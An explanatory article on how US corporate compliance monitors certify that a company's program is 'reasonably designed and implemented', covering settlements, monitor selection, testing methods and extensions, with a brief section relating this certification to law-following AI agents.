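# Monitors' final certification that a compliance program is reasonably designed and implemented, and its use as a standard for law-following AI agents

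## Corporate monitors and the certificate that ends their work

A corporate monitor is an outsider, usually a lawyer, who spends a fixed period at a company that has broken the law, judging whether it can now prevent and detect further violations. The company pays the monitor, but the monitor answers to the government or a court. In the United States, many monitorships begin with a settlement between the company and prosecutors at the Department of Justice.

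The monitor examines the company's compliance program, meaning the policies, controls, training, reporting lines and discipline the company uses to try to prevent and detect violations of law. At the end of this period of work, called a monitorship, the monitor issues a final certification, which states in writing whether the program is "reasonably designed and implemented" to prevent and detect violations. If the monitor cannot certify the program, prosecutors have a reason to extend the company's supervision.

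### Settlements that lead to a monitorship

Prosecutors with a criminal case against a company often settle it before trial. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a formal charge and the agreement in court, then postpone prosecution while the company meets set conditions. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge, and the parties keep the agreement rather than filing it. These definitions come from *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford, 2008), a memorandum Morford issued as acting deputy attorney general, the second-ranking post in the Justice Department. He defined the terms because lawyers and courts had been using them loosely. A plea agreement is harsher because the company pleads guilty and a court convicts it.

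The conditions usually include a penalty, cooperation with investigators and repairs to the compliance program. A monitor is optional. Morford thought one appropriate where a company has no effective program or still has to build internal controls, and probably unnecessary where it has left the line of business in which the crime occurred. He also ruled out using a monitor as a punishment. Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, writes in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (2026) that authorities impose monitors when they do not trust the company to repair itself, and that they want credible information about whether reform is happening.

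Under Morford's principles, a monitor's duties should go no further than reducing the risk that the company's misconduct will recur. The monitor does not investigate past misconduct, although knowing what happened may help in judging the company's fixes. A monitor at a company that paid bribes therefore studies its controls against bribery and would ordinarily have no reason to examine its pollution records. The final certification is likewise limited to the kind of violation that led to the monitor's appointment.

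### Who chooses, pays and instructs the monitor

The company proposes candidates for monitor, and the government chooses among them. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) sets out the current procedure in the department's Criminal Division, which Galeotti then headed. After signing the agreement, the company proposes three to five candidates and names its first choice. Prosecutors interview each candidate and send a recommendation to a standing committee, which includes an ethics official. Galeotti's target for the whole process is sixty business days. Morford had already barred any single division head or US attorney (the chief federal prosecutor of a district) from choosing a monitor alone, and had required the deputy attorney general's office to approve every choice.

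A monitor who hopes for later work from the company may go easy on it. Candidates must therefore certify that they have no relationship with the company and have not worked for it in the past two years, and the company must promise not to hire the monitor for some time afterward. Morford set that period at one year or more. In the Criminal Division it is now at least two years, and the Department of Justice's *Monitor Selection Policy* (2023), which covers US attorneys' offices, raised it to three. Even with these rules, monitors still have an interest in being shortlisted by the next company.

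Companies have long objected to monitors' fees. Company officials told Congress's audit office, the GAO (2009), that they had little leverage over the amount and scope of monitors' work and wanted the department's help. Galeotti gave companies much of what they had asked for. Agreements must now cap the monitor's hourly rates. The monitor must also submit a budget for the whole monitorship at the start and a new estimate before each phase of review, which cannot begin until the Criminal Division approves the estimate. These rules protect the company from an open-ended bill, but they also limit how much testing the monitor can do to support the final certification. This limit matters more the larger the company is.

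The agreement sets out the monitor's task, and the monitor is not an employee or agent of the company or the government. The monitor is also not the company's attorney, so the company may not seek legal advice from the monitor. Reports may go to both the company and the government, and typically cover what the monitor has done, whether the company is keeping the agreement and what it still needs to change. Morford advised monitors to report new misconduct only to the government in some cases, such as when senior managers took part in it or somebody was obstructing justice. The public rarely sees the reports. Root Martinez considers this secrecy a well-founded complaint about monitorships, along with their cost and the risk of cronyism in selecting monitors.

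### A three-year term, from work plan to release

Monitors' terms vary in length, but three years is common. Suppose a manufacturer has admitted that its foreign sales agents paid bribes and has accepted a monitor for three years.

The monitor begins with a work plan listing the subsidiaries to visit, the records to pull and the people to interview. The first review follows, which may take much of the first year and ends in a report with recommendations. The monitor might find that nobody at the manufacturer checks who owns the sales agencies it hires, and recommend an ownership check before any payment goes out.

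The manufacturer does not have to accept the monitor's recommendations. Morford left the program's design to the company, reasoning that a monitor is not responsible to its shareholders. But if the company rejects a recommendation, the company or the monitor should report the refusal and the company's reasons to the government, and prosecutors can consider the refusal when they decide whether the company has met its obligations under the agreement. Galeotti took a softer tone, saying that prosecutors should not automatically treat a company's objection as a sign that it takes compliance lightly, or a monitor's reasonable request as an intrusion. He also required the company, the monitor and the government to meet together at least twice a year.

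In follow-up reviews in the second and third years, the monitor checks whether the company has carried out the accepted recommendations and whether staff use the new controls. For the manufacturer, the monitor pulls recent payments to sales agencies and looks for the ownership checks. After the last review, the monitor gives or refuses the final certification.

Monitors have limited time to test a compliance program. Morford expected a monitor to need longer if the company had not yet designed its program when the monitorship began, since the monitor can't test a program until it exists. If the manufacturer starts its ownership checks in month thirty, the monitor has only six months to see them work. A certificate signed after those six months is based on much less experience than one signed after the controls have run for two years, even if the wording is identical.

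### The monitor's word, the executives' word and the government's decision

The monitor's final certification is separate from the company certification, which the company's own executives sign. Galeotti describes the company certification as part of every Criminal Division corporate resolution, with or without a monitor. At the end of the agreement, company leaders certify personally, under penalty of law, that the company has an effective compliance program reasonably designed to prevent the misconduct from recurring. Kenneth Polite, who led the division when it introduced the requirement in 2022, said he meant it to strengthen chief compliance officers inside their companies, not to punish them, according to an account on the legal site Mondaq.

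By 2025 the same signature also mattered in deciding whether to impose a monitor. Galeotti told prosecutors to ask what a monitor would add beyond it, and argued that it gives leaders a powerful incentive to keep to the agreement even without a monitor. The argument has some merit, since an executive who risks prosecution for a false statement has good reason to check carefully before signing, and knows the company better than any outsider. But the executive also wants the agreement to end, and prosecutors impose monitors on companies they no longer trust to report on themselves, so the company certification seems least reliable where a monitor would be most useful.

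The government, and in some cases a court, decides whether to release the company; neither signature releases it. Under Morford's principles, most agreements should let prosecutors extend the monitorship if the company has not met its obligations, and end it early if circumstances have changed enough, for example because a buyer with a sound compliance program has acquired the company. At the end of a successful deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors ask the court to dismiss the charge. After a non-prosecution agreement there is no charge to dismiss, and after a guilty plea the conviction stands.

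The monitor's final certification is strong evidence for the government's decision, but the government still makes that decision. A company can leave a monitorship without a certification, as some did when the department ended monitorships early in 2025. A press release announcing the end of a monitorship therefore may not show whether the monitor certified the program.

### When prosecutors appoint monitors, and who now supervises the companies

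Department policy on appointing monitors has shifted back and forth since 2008. WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Guidance Regarding the Selection and Use of Monitors* (2008) recounts that Morford's memorandum appeared on the eve of a congressional hearing at which John Ashcroft, a former attorney general, was due to testify about his own appointment as a monitor. Morford told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's benefits against its cost and its effect on the company's operations. Ten years later Brian Benczkowski, then head of the Criminal Division, made the policy less favorable to monitors. His memorandum, the Department of Justice's *Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2018), extended Morford's principles to plea agreements and advised prosecutors to favor a monitor "only where there is a demonstrated need" and a clear benefit relative to the projected costs and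 burdens. JD Supra reported Benczkowski's count that about one in three corporate resolutions over the previous five years had involved a monitor.

Lisa Monaco, deputy attorney general under President Biden, reopened the question in October 2021 with a first set of changes and an advisory group on corporate crime. Her longer memorandum of September 2022 told, among other things, every part of the department without a public process for selecting monitors to adopt one. The US attorneys' offices did so in March 2023. Their policy lists ten factors for deciding whether a company needs a monitor, and it repeats Benczkowski's key sentence but drops the word "only" and the phrase about costs and burdens. The two texts govern different offices, so the comparison has limits, but the cuts show fairly well which way the department was leaning.

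In May 2025, Galeotti issued a memorandum that was less favorable to monitors. Criminal Division prosecutors must now consider whether a repeat of the crime would significantly affect US interests, whether another regulator can supervise the company, how good the company's compliance program already is, and whether the company can test and update it without help. That year the division's Fraud Section brought fifteen corporate enforcement actions, three of them indictments, and imposed no monitors in its resolutions, according to the lawyer Sean Tonolli. It is hard to say how much of this the memorandum caused, because companies that repair their programs before settling have always had a better chance of avoiding a monitor, and one year is a short record.

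A reorganization in 2026 then changed who does the supervising. The White House announced a National Fraud Enforcement Division in January, and the rule giving it formal authority took effect on August 24 (Gibson Dunn, *The National Fraud Enforcement Division*, 2026). The new division absorbed the Criminal Division's Tax Section and its units for health care fraud and for market, government and consumer fraud (Ropes & Gray, *DOJ's New National Fraud Enforcement Division Signals Where It Will Focus*, 2026). Some specialized units stayed in the Criminal Division, in a renamed White Collar and Corporate Enforcement Section. The two divisions share authority over most fraud prosecutions, but only the new one has authority over tax fraud and health plan fraud (Day, Feagles and Vrestona, *What DOJ Fraud Division Rule Resolves And What It Doesn't*, 2026).

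The Fraud Division has a Corporate Enforcement Section. In *The Fraud Division's Enforcement Priorities*, the division's head, McDonald (2026), writes that the section's experts are to make sure prosecutors apply the department's policies on companies fairly and consistently. In October, Appel (2026) reported in *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* that the section will also oversee companies' compliance with criminal resolutions. A company that settles with the Fraud Division will therefore have to satisfy this section. A company that settles with the Criminal Division or a US attorney presumably still deals with the prosecutors who signed its agreement.

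It is less clear which rules on monitors apply to Fraud Division cases. MLex reported in October that the division's prosecutors should follow the department's broader policies on corporate enforcement. Morford wrote for the whole department, but Galeotti addressed his memorandum to Criminal Division personnel, so his rules on fee caps and joint meetings apply to Fraud Division cases only if that division adopts them.

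### AI agents and the interest in a certificate

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions on a computer to reach a goal. A law-following AI is an agent designed to refuse actions that would be illegal if a human took them.

Companies now give such agents work that employees used to do, and prosecutors have begun to treat the agents as something a compliance program must control. On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the administration calls "Super Intelligence". Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force behind the guidance, urged companies to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". According to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, prosecutors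 will ask whether a company can use its records to establish reliably both what people told the system to do and what it did.

The guidance creates no new legal duties, and the department says it will not act as a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The guidance does not set up a certificate for agents, but a monitor at a company where agents approve payments or screen customers can hardly certify the compliance program without assessing the agents. Legal scholars who want law-following AI face a related problem, because a buyer, a regulator or a court would need some way to know whether a given agent follows the law. Nobody can check beforehand everything an agent might do, just as no monitor can watch every employee. The monitor's certificate already addresses that difficulty. An outsider examines the controls, tests a sample of what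 they produce, and vouches for the system without promising that no one will break the law.

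## What "reasonably designed and implemented" means and how monitors test it

Prosecutors write the standard for the monitor's final certification into the settlement, usually in an attachment on the monitor's duties. They have used almost the same wording for more than a decade, in cases involving quite different crimes.

Braskem, a Brazilian petrochemical company, agreed in December 2016 to plead guilty over a scheme to pay $250 million to Brazilian officials. The human rights group Equipo Nizkor reproduces the agreement in *Full text of the Plea Agreement between BRASKEM S.A. and the U.S. authorities*. Braskem's monitor had to certify whether the company's compliance program was "reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect violations of the anti-corruption laws."

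TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, agreed in October 2024 to plead guilty to a conspiracy that included failing to keep an adequate anti-money-laundering program. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) applies the same phrase to other laws: the Bank Secrecy Act, which makes financial firms watch for and report suspicious transactions, and the laws against money laundering and other illicit finance.

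MoneyGram, a money transfer company, signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2012, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2018) later refiled in court. MoneyGram's monitor had to certify whether the program was "reasonably designed and implemented to detect and prevent fraud and money laundering." The same test covered the company's duties under the Bank Secrecy Act. The monitor had to certify this in each of at least four yearly follow-up reviews, rather than only once near the end, as Braskem's and TD Bank's monitors had to, so the company would learn early whether it was on course to pass.

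### The clause word by word

"Designed" concerns whether the program, as written, would work if everyone followed it. TD Bank's program would not have worked, because since at least 2008 its monitoring system had left out whole types of transactions worth trillions of dollars a year. An employee who followed every procedure would still have missed them.

MoneyGram had a different design problem. In March 2007 its fraud department proposed cutting off any outlet owner who drew 40 fraud complaints in a year, with lower limits for shorter periods. The sales side never approved this. In November 2008 it accepted a much weaker rule that applied only to owners who accounted for more than one percent of the company's fraud complaints worldwide, or about 270 complaints at that year's volume.

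"Implemented" concerns whether people use the program. MoneyGram, for example, did not consistently enforce even its weak rule before April 2009. Dan Ray, a forensic accountant who has twice served as a monitor, says in the Daily Journal's *The Secret Life of Corporate Monitors* that many companies have a policy manual, but what matters is whether they use it or keep it as "a nice book sitting on the shelf."

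The attachments on monitors' duties don't define "reasonably", but their instructions give some idea of what prosecutors mean. TD Bank's monitor is to consider the bank's size, its customers, the countries where it operates and the limits of its technology. A program that would be reasonable for a small exporter could be inadequate for a global bank. Cost presumably counts too, but a company can't justify a weak program just by giving it a small budget. Prosecutors faulted TD Bank for holding spending flat from year to year, including on its money laundering controls, while the business and its risks grew.

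"Reasonably" most naturally applies to "implemented" as well as to "designed." If so, a monitor can still certify a program when employees occasionally skip a control, and the monitor decides how much skipping is acceptable.

"Prevent" and "detect" are separate tasks, and a company can do one without the other. MoneyGram's fraud department was quite good at detection. It was compiling complaints in a database by 2003, and in 2007 it picked out 32 Canadian outlets for immediate closure. The company's anti-money-laundering director called them "the worst of the worst," but senior executives kept all 32 open.

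Including "detect" also makes it harder to hold violations against a company. If a company uncovers a bribe through its own audit, stops the payments and disciplines those responsible, its program is partly working. Better detection can even increase the number of known violations, at least for a while.

The certification clause is in the present tense, so the monitor certifies the program as it stands at the end of the monitorship and makes no promise about how the company will run it afterward. Braskem's agreement did require the monitor to assess how sustainable the company's improvements were, but in a separate report.

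### The Sentencing Guidelines and later violations

The phrase resembles language in §8B2.1 of the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which judges consult when they set a convicted company's fine. The fine can be lower if the company had an effective compliance program when the crime occurred. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Programs in Chapter Eight* (2004) added §8B2.1 after a multiyear review and partly in response to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a corporate accounting law that followed the Enron scandal.

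Section 8B2.1 of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* requires a company's compliance program to be "reasonably designed, implemented, and enforced so that the program is generally effective" against criminal conduct. It adds that failing to prevent or detect the offense in question "does not necessarily mean" that the program is not generally effective. This qualification is needed because a judge reaches §8B2.1 only after a conviction. If one crime were enough to show that a program didn't work, no company could qualify.

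The monitor's clause omits two terms that appear in §8B2.1, "enforced" and "generally effective." A monitor would probably treat enforcement as part of implementation. The second omission matters more, because "generally effective" is a claim about results, though a vague one, and the certificate contains no such claim. The certificate applies a process standard, which tests how a company built and runs its program. An outcome standard would test measured results, such as whether violations stay below a maximum rate. §8B2.1 has elements of both standards.

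The certificate therefore does not mean that violations are absent or even rare. Diamant, Stokes and colleagues, Gibson Dunn lawyers who have worked on monitorships, make a milder version of this point in *Compliance Monitors*. They tell companies that "reasonably designed and implemented" does not necessarily mean that the program prevents and detects every potential violation.

If a monitor certifies a program in June and a salesman pays a bribe in September, the bribe doesn't prove that the certificate was wrong. If the salesman forged papers that got past a working check, the certificate may have been correct. If managers had quietly switched the check off in May, the certificate was already wrong when the monitor signed it, and would have been even if nobody had paid a bribe.

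A later violation is still evidence. It counts for more if it came soon after the certificate, went through the very control the monitor had tested, or was one of many like it. Results also matter before the monitor signs, since a monitor who kept finding new violations could hardly call the program reasonable. Under its wider instructions, TD Bank's monitor must evaluate the "effectiveness" of the bank's programs throughout the term, even though the certificate doesn't use that word.

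The Bank Secrecy Act requires financial firms to have an anti-money-laundering program, so running a bad one is itself a violation. TD Bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, found that the bank had failed to maintain a program "reasonably designed to assure and monitor compliance" with the act, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement. A monitor who certifies a program required by the act comes close to certifying that the bank now obeys that part of the law. Foreign bribery law also requires many companies to keep adequate accounting controls, but its central rule forbids the bribe itself, and a company with an excellent program can still break that rule.

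### How the wording compares with other promises

Company executives, courts and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, use similar phrases that commit the speaker to different things.

TD Bank's executives, including chief executives and the officers in charge of money laundering compliance, must eventually sign a company certification that the program is "reasonably and effectively designed to detect and prevent violations" throughout the bank's operations. They certify more than the monitor does, since their certification covers effectiveness and the whole business, but it is based on their own "review and understanding."

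Some company certifications are narrower. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amendment to and Extension of Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2018) required MoneyGram's chief executive and compliance chief to certify only that the company had met its obligations under the agreement, relying in good faith on what key employees told them.

"Substantial compliance" comes from civil cases in which a court orders an institution, such as a police department or a prison system, to carry out a list of reforms. The court or its monitor then checks each reform. The test allows small lapses, and it is easier to apply than the corporate clause because the duties are specific. The parties can even set a numerical threshold, such as the share of sampled files that must meet a requirement. But an institution can complete every reform and still break the law in ways the list doesn't cover.

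"Reasonable assurance" is an auditor's phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence. In some privacy orders, including one against Facebook in 2012, the FTC required an outside assessor to certify every two years that the company's privacy controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. The FTC's 2009 order against MoneyGram required an anti-fraud program "reasonably designed to protect U.S. and Canadian consumers" (FTC, 2018).

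| Statement | Who makes it | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Final certification | Monitor | The program is reasonably designed and implemented when the monitor signs |
| Company certification (TD Bank) | Executives | The program is reasonably and effectively designed, throughout the company's operations |
| Substantial compliance | Court or its monitor | The institution has done what the court's order lists, apart from minor lapses |
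| Reasonable assurance (FTC privacy orders) | Outside assessor | The controls worked well enough throughout the period under review |

The privacy assessor's statement covers a period of time, so in one respect it is more demanding than the monitor's. A control that worked only in the last month of a two-year period should fail the assessor's test but might pass the monitor's.

### From evidence to a yes or no

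The agreements with Braskem, MoneyGram and TD Bank all have monitors work from documents, direct observation of systems and procedures, interviews, and their own studies and tests. They also instruct monitors to be selective, and none of the three had to review every business line, activity or market.

A monitor therefore begins with a risk assessment to decide where to look. The former prosecutors Nicholas Goldin and Joshua Levine describe this process for bribery cases in a chapter of Barkow, Barofsky and Perrelli's *Guide to Monitorships* (2022). The monitor usually includes the country where the known bribes occurred, then adds others based on public corruption rankings, the company's own audits and how much business it does with governments. They recommend some variety in size and location so that the monitor can tell a local problem from a company-wide one.

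Interviews often start with senior executives, who can explain how the program is supposed to work, and then move to the employees who have to use it. Companies sometimes want their lawyers in the room. In Barkow, Barofsky and colleagues' *The Guide to Monitorships* (2024), the Gibson Dunn lawyers Michael Diamant, George Hazel and Kristen Limarzi warn that some employees will be less candid with a lawyer present. Their own team held confidential office hours where staff could speak to the monitor alone.

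Transaction testing can reveal problems that interviews miss. Forensic accountants pick out payments with warning signs, such as an unusual fee to a third party, and trace each one to see whether employees followed the company's rules. Goldin and Levine suggest that monitors test a hotline by submitting invented complaints in several languages, with only a few people at the company forewarned, and tracking what happens to each complaint. To test discipline, the monitor reads the files of past investigations and checks whether proven misconduct had consequences, including for pay.

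MoneyGram's experience shows why monitors need to test controls as well as read about them. In April 2015 the company introduced a new system to block transfers to people it had already identified as receiving fraud proceeds. The system let a substantial number of those transfers through until October 2016. The company knew about the problem and did not adequately disclose it to prosecutors. The system was an improvement on paper, but a monitor could find the fault by comparing the people the company had flagged with those it had paid.

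Under the TD Bank and Braskem agreements, monitors may rely on the company's internal auditors instead of doing all the testing themselves, if they have confidence in the quality of the auditors' work. Diamant, Hazel and Limarzi favor this where possible, because it costs less and trains the people who will have to keep testing the program after the monitor leaves. They describe a case in which the government wanted the monitor to hire an accountant and the company persuaded it to accept internal audit instead. But a monitor who relies on internal auditors depends partly on the company's assessment of itself, so repeating some of their tests would be a sensible precaution.

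Even an extensive review covers only part of a large company. Siemens, the German engineering group, had a monitor for four years after it settled bribery charges in 2008. According to Diamant and colleagues, the monitor's team reviewed about 51,000 documents in eleven languages and examined operations in 39 countries, though in 19 of them it looked only at particular issues. Auditors working for the monitor also held 1,026 meetings. The team still met only 0.83% of Siemens employees outside manufacturing.

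After each review, the monitor recommends changes. In the TD Bank and Braskem agreements, the company has 150 days to carry out the first set and 120 days for later ones. A company that objects must propose another way to achieve the same purpose. At the next review, the monitor checks whether the company made the changes and whether they work. The monitor bases the certificate largely on these repeat checks.

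### An invented example: payments in three countries

Suppose the invented manufacturer whose foreign sales agents paid bribes has a three-year monitorship that runs on the latest dates the TD Bank and Braskem agreements allow.

For the first review, the monitor chooses Brazil, where the bribes occurred; Vietnam, where most of the customers are state-owned; and Poland, a quiet market that headquarters staff rarely visit. In the first report, in month nine, the monitor recommends that the company start checking who owns each sales agency before paying it. By month fourteen, the company has built the check into its payment software.

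The second review begins in month fifteen. Accountants draw sixty recent payments at random from each country. In Brazil and Poland, every sampled payment has a completed check dated before the money was sent, but in Vietnam nineteen of the sixty do not.

A finance clerk explains that the software has an "urgent" button that releases the money at once and lets staff do the check later, and that sales managers ask for it near the end of each quarter. The written policy was sound, but employees were using the button to get around it. When the accountants look into the nineteen payments, they find that one agency belongs to the wife of a government purchasing official. The monitor immediately reports this payment to the company and to prosecutors.

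The second report, in month nineteen, recommends removing the button, vetting the agencies behind the nineteen payments and disciplining the managers responsible. The company objects to the first recommendation because some payments really are urgent. It proposes instead that only the compliance office release urgent payments, after a same-day check. The monitor agrees that this serves the same purpose, and the company makes the change by month twenty-three.

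In the third review, which begins in month twenty-four, the accountants sample sixty Vietnamese payments made since the change, and all of them pass. At the monitor's request, the clerk tries to release a payment without a check, and the software blocks it. A test complaint sent to the hotline in Vietnamese reaches an investigator within two days. Personnel files show that two sales managers lost their bonuses. The monitor reports these results in month twenty-eight and, after confirming that the control is still running, certifies the program in month thirty-five.

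The work is careful and the certificate seems justified, but sixty clean payments can't rule out a low failure rate. If employees were still skipping the check on 5% of payments, a random sample of sixty would come up clean only about 5% of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046), so the sample is good evidence against a failure rate that high. But if they were skipping it on 1% of payments, the sample would come up clean about 55% of the time. An office that makes 2,000 payments a year could be sending out twenty unchecked ones, and the monitor would probably not know. To rule out a 1% rate with similar confidence, the accountants would need about 300 clean payments.

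Real monitors often choose payments by their warning signs instead of at random. This is usually a better way to find problems, but the results can't be used to estimate how often the control fails overall. Sampling completed checks also won't catch an agency that lies convincingly about who owns it.

### How much testing is enough

Practitioners rely on judgment rather than a fixed rule to decide how much a monitor should test. Goldin and Levine observe that a monitor could always do more testing, just as a company could always add more controls. How many countries to visit or employees to interview "often comes down to good judgement." They worry mainly about monitors doing too much, and urge them to keep asking whether each procedure is worth its cost. That concern is reasonable, because the company pays for all the work and its managers are distracted by it. But a monitor who stops too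 early may certify a program that doesn't work, and the company has little reason to object.

Monitors often have less time to test controls than a three-year term suggests. If each step happens on the latest date TD Bank's agreement allows, the monitor delivers the third report on day 840, the bank has 120 days to carry out any new recommendations, until day 960, and the certificate is due by about day 1,065. The monitor would then have about fifteen weeks to watch the last changes in operation. The agreement sets deadlines for reviews and reports, but it doesn't set a minimum time that a control must have worked before the monitor can certify it.

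Diamant, Hazel and Limarzi recall a company that finished one of the monitor's first recommendations, a technological overhaul of one of its systems, only in the run-up to certification. They concede that such late changes leave little time to see whether a new system is effective, but they would still have a monitor recommend an extension only for "clear and convincing reasons." This standard favors certification. If the monitor has barely seen a central control in use, the lack of evidence seems a good enough reason to ask for more time.

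They also propose that monitors offer informal "suggestions" instead of formal recommendations in the final year, so that the company isn't still working through required changes when the certificate is due. The company can act on the suggestions as it goes, and the monitor can cite the company's response as support for certifying. This seems harmless for small adjustments, but it would keep a serious weakness off the list of things the company must fix.

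The clause leaves little room for a qualified answer. The monitor certifies "whether" the program meets the standard, and the agreements with Braskem, MoneyGram and TD Bank contain no separate procedure for a partial or conditional yes. A monitor with reservations can put them in the accompanying report. Braskem's monitor had to deliver one sixty days before the end of the term, covering which recommendations the company had carried out and how likely its improvements were to last. These reports are confidential, so outsiders usually learn only that the monitor certified the program. For example, Willkie's *MoneyGram announces end of DPA* (2021) reports that when MoneyGram's agreement was about to end in 2021, the company announced that its monitor had certified that the program met the required standard.

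If TD Bank's monitor finds that the program falls short, prosecutors may extend the monitorship or declare that the bank has breached its plea agreement. A monitor with doubts about one part of a large program must therefore either certify the program without showing those doubts or refuse and possibly put the whole settlement at risk. Annual certificates like MoneyGram's ease this problem somewhat, because a refusal in the second year leaves time to fix the program.

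No published rule specifies how good a program must be or how long the monitor must test it. Section 8B2.1 lists what a program needs, including written standards and board oversight, but does not set a passing standard. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2020), which the department has since updated, directs prosecutors to consider how adequate and effective a program was at the time of the offense and again when they decide on charges. Its three broad questions are whether the program is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. The department's memoranda on monitors mostly cover when to appoint a monitor and how to choose one.

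Prosecutors can write numerical rules when they have something to count. Under the 2018 amendment, MoneyGram had to calculate every month what share of the money paid out at each outlet was linked to fraud complaints. If the share exceeded 5% for three months in a row, the company had to suspend the outlet while it investigated. This outcome standard was possible because defrauded customers complain. People who pay and take bribes generally don't, so a similar threshold for Braskem would have measured mainly how many bribes the company had found.

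## How often certification is delayed or a monitorship extended

Nobody appears to publish how often monitorships run past their original end date. In 2009 the GAO found that the Justice Department had no measures of what its deferred and non-prosecution agreements achieved, and suggested tracking whether companies carried out the terms. The GAO has since marked the recommendation as implemented, but the public still has no official record of how each monitorship ended.

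The Department of Justice's Fraud Section published its first list of monitors in April 2020, with 13 active monitorships, according to Willkie's *DOJ publishes list of active monitors* (2020). By February 2025, the department's *List of Independent Compliance Monitors for Active and Previous Fraud Section Monitorships* (2025) covered 37, including finished ones. Each entry gives the monitor, the company, the year of appointment and the unit in charge. The list doesn't include end dates, extensions or certifications.

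### A count by hand

Court papers, company announcements and press reports show that at least six of the 37 monitorships lasted longer than planned. The companies were Biomet, an American medical device maker; Bilfinger, a German engineering services group; Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction conglomerate; Embraer, a Brazilian aircraft maker; Mobile TeleSystems (MTS), a Russian telecommunications company; and Ericsson, a Swedish telecommunications equipment maker.

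Six of 37 is 16%. But at least five of the 37 monitorships were still in their original terms in February 2025 or had just begun: two at the commodity trader Glencore and one each at Austal USA, NatWest Markets and Balfour Beatty Communities. Without those five, the share is six of 32, or about 19%.

The six known extensions are a minimum, because the count didn't involve checking the other companies one by one, and some of them may have had extensions that drew no attention. All six come from the unit that prosecutes foreign bribery, which handled 25 of the 37 monitorships. Anti-bribery programs may take longer to repair, because they involve sales agents in many countries. But specialist lawyers and journalists also follow bribery cases closely, so an extension in one is more likely to make the news.

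The list also covers only one section of the department. It leaves out HSBC, TD Bank, the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, the California utility PG&E and MoneyGram. MoneyGram's 2012 agreement came with a five-year monitorship. Prosecutors extended the agreement in 2018, and the monitor's work did not end until 2021. *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) covers 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that the department signed with listed companies between 2001 and 2019. A third of them, roughly 64, required a monitor, and that count excludes guilty pleas and private companies.

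A better count would start from the corporate settlement databases that the Duke, Virginia and Stanford law schools maintain, then search each company's court docket and securities filings. The numbers would still be small. Radical Compliance's *DOJ Monitorship Policy Disappears* counts eleven monitors appointed in the first Trump administration and seven under President Biden, which matches the Fraud Section's list. With 32 cases, one more extension raises the rate by three percentage points, so a change in the rate from one administration to the next would be weak evidence of a trend.

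### Where extensions come to light

Whether the public hears about an extension depends partly on the type of settlement. Prosecutors who want to extend a deferred prosecution agreement file a motion in court explaining why, while the parties to a non-prosecution agreement can extend it by exchanging letters.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members review one another's enforcement of bribery laws, asked the United States in 2020 to publicize the extension and completion of both types of agreement in foreign bribery cases. The Justice Department answered that since October 2020 it had posted the court filings for deferred prosecution agreements on its website, including any extension and the reasons for it. The OECD (2022) considered its request fully implemented, although the answer covers only agreements that were already filed in court.

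Securities filings disclose some extensions. Embraer disclosed its extension in a filing of April 1, 2020, according to Willkie's *Embraer agrees to extend FCPA monitorship for 90 days* (2020). The extra 90 days were to end on April 22, so the original term must have ended in late January, about ten weeks before the filing. A private company might not have disclosed the extension at all.

The word "extension" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to an agreement or a monitorship, and counts of the two would differ. Prosecutors sometimes extend an agreement for reasons unrelated to the compliance program. Gibson Dunn (2015) reports that in 2014 they extended agreements with Barclays, UBS and Standard Chartered to finish ongoing investigations while the agreements were still in force. Some monitorships cover only part of an agreement's term. Diamant and colleagues describe a "hybrid" arrangement,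 used for the oil services company Weatherford in 2013, in which an outside monitor typically works for 18 months and the company then reports on itself for another 18.

Comparing agencies is harder still, because some settlements don't allow extensions. Diamant and colleagues found no extension clause in the Environmental Protection Agency's three-year settlement with Volkswagen, or in New York State's two-year monitorship of the German bank Commerzbank. In a case against LAN Airlines, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) kept sole discretion to extend the monitorship or the company's self-reporting for up to 48 months. When a monitorship can't be extended, the fact that it ended on time isn't evidence that the company was ready.

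Refusals to certify are the hardest events to find, because a monitor who can't certify a program usually tells only the company and the government. The public may later see an extension, but prosecutors don't have to mention the certificate when they explain it. In their letter on Odebrecht, for example, prosecutors listed what the company had failed to do but didn't say whether the monitor had declined to certify.

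### The fight over monitors' reports

Monitors' reports would settle most of these questions, but companies and the Justice Department have fought to keep them secret. In 2013 the news organization 100Reporters requested the Siemens monitorship records under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Diamant and colleagues, whose firm supplied the monitor's American counsel, the department released about 500 pages and withheld about 4,300, including work plans and annual reports.

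The federal district court in Washington largely accepted the department's main argument. Agencies may withhold papers that record their thinking before a decision, and the court held that this protection can cover a monitor's papers, as it does an outside consultant's. The department could therefore withhold annual reports, presentations and draft work plans, and with them the results of a monitor's tests. It could not withhold final work plans, which show what the monitor planned to test, because the court treated them as decisions already made.

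HSBC signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2012, and a customer later asked the judge in charge of the case to release the monitor's report. In 2016 the judge ordered publication of a redacted version, but the federal appeals court in New York reversed the order in 2017. The public has a right to see documents that help a court do its work. The appeals court held that the report was not one of them, even though it had been filed with the court, because the judge had no general power to supervise how the bank carried out the agreement.

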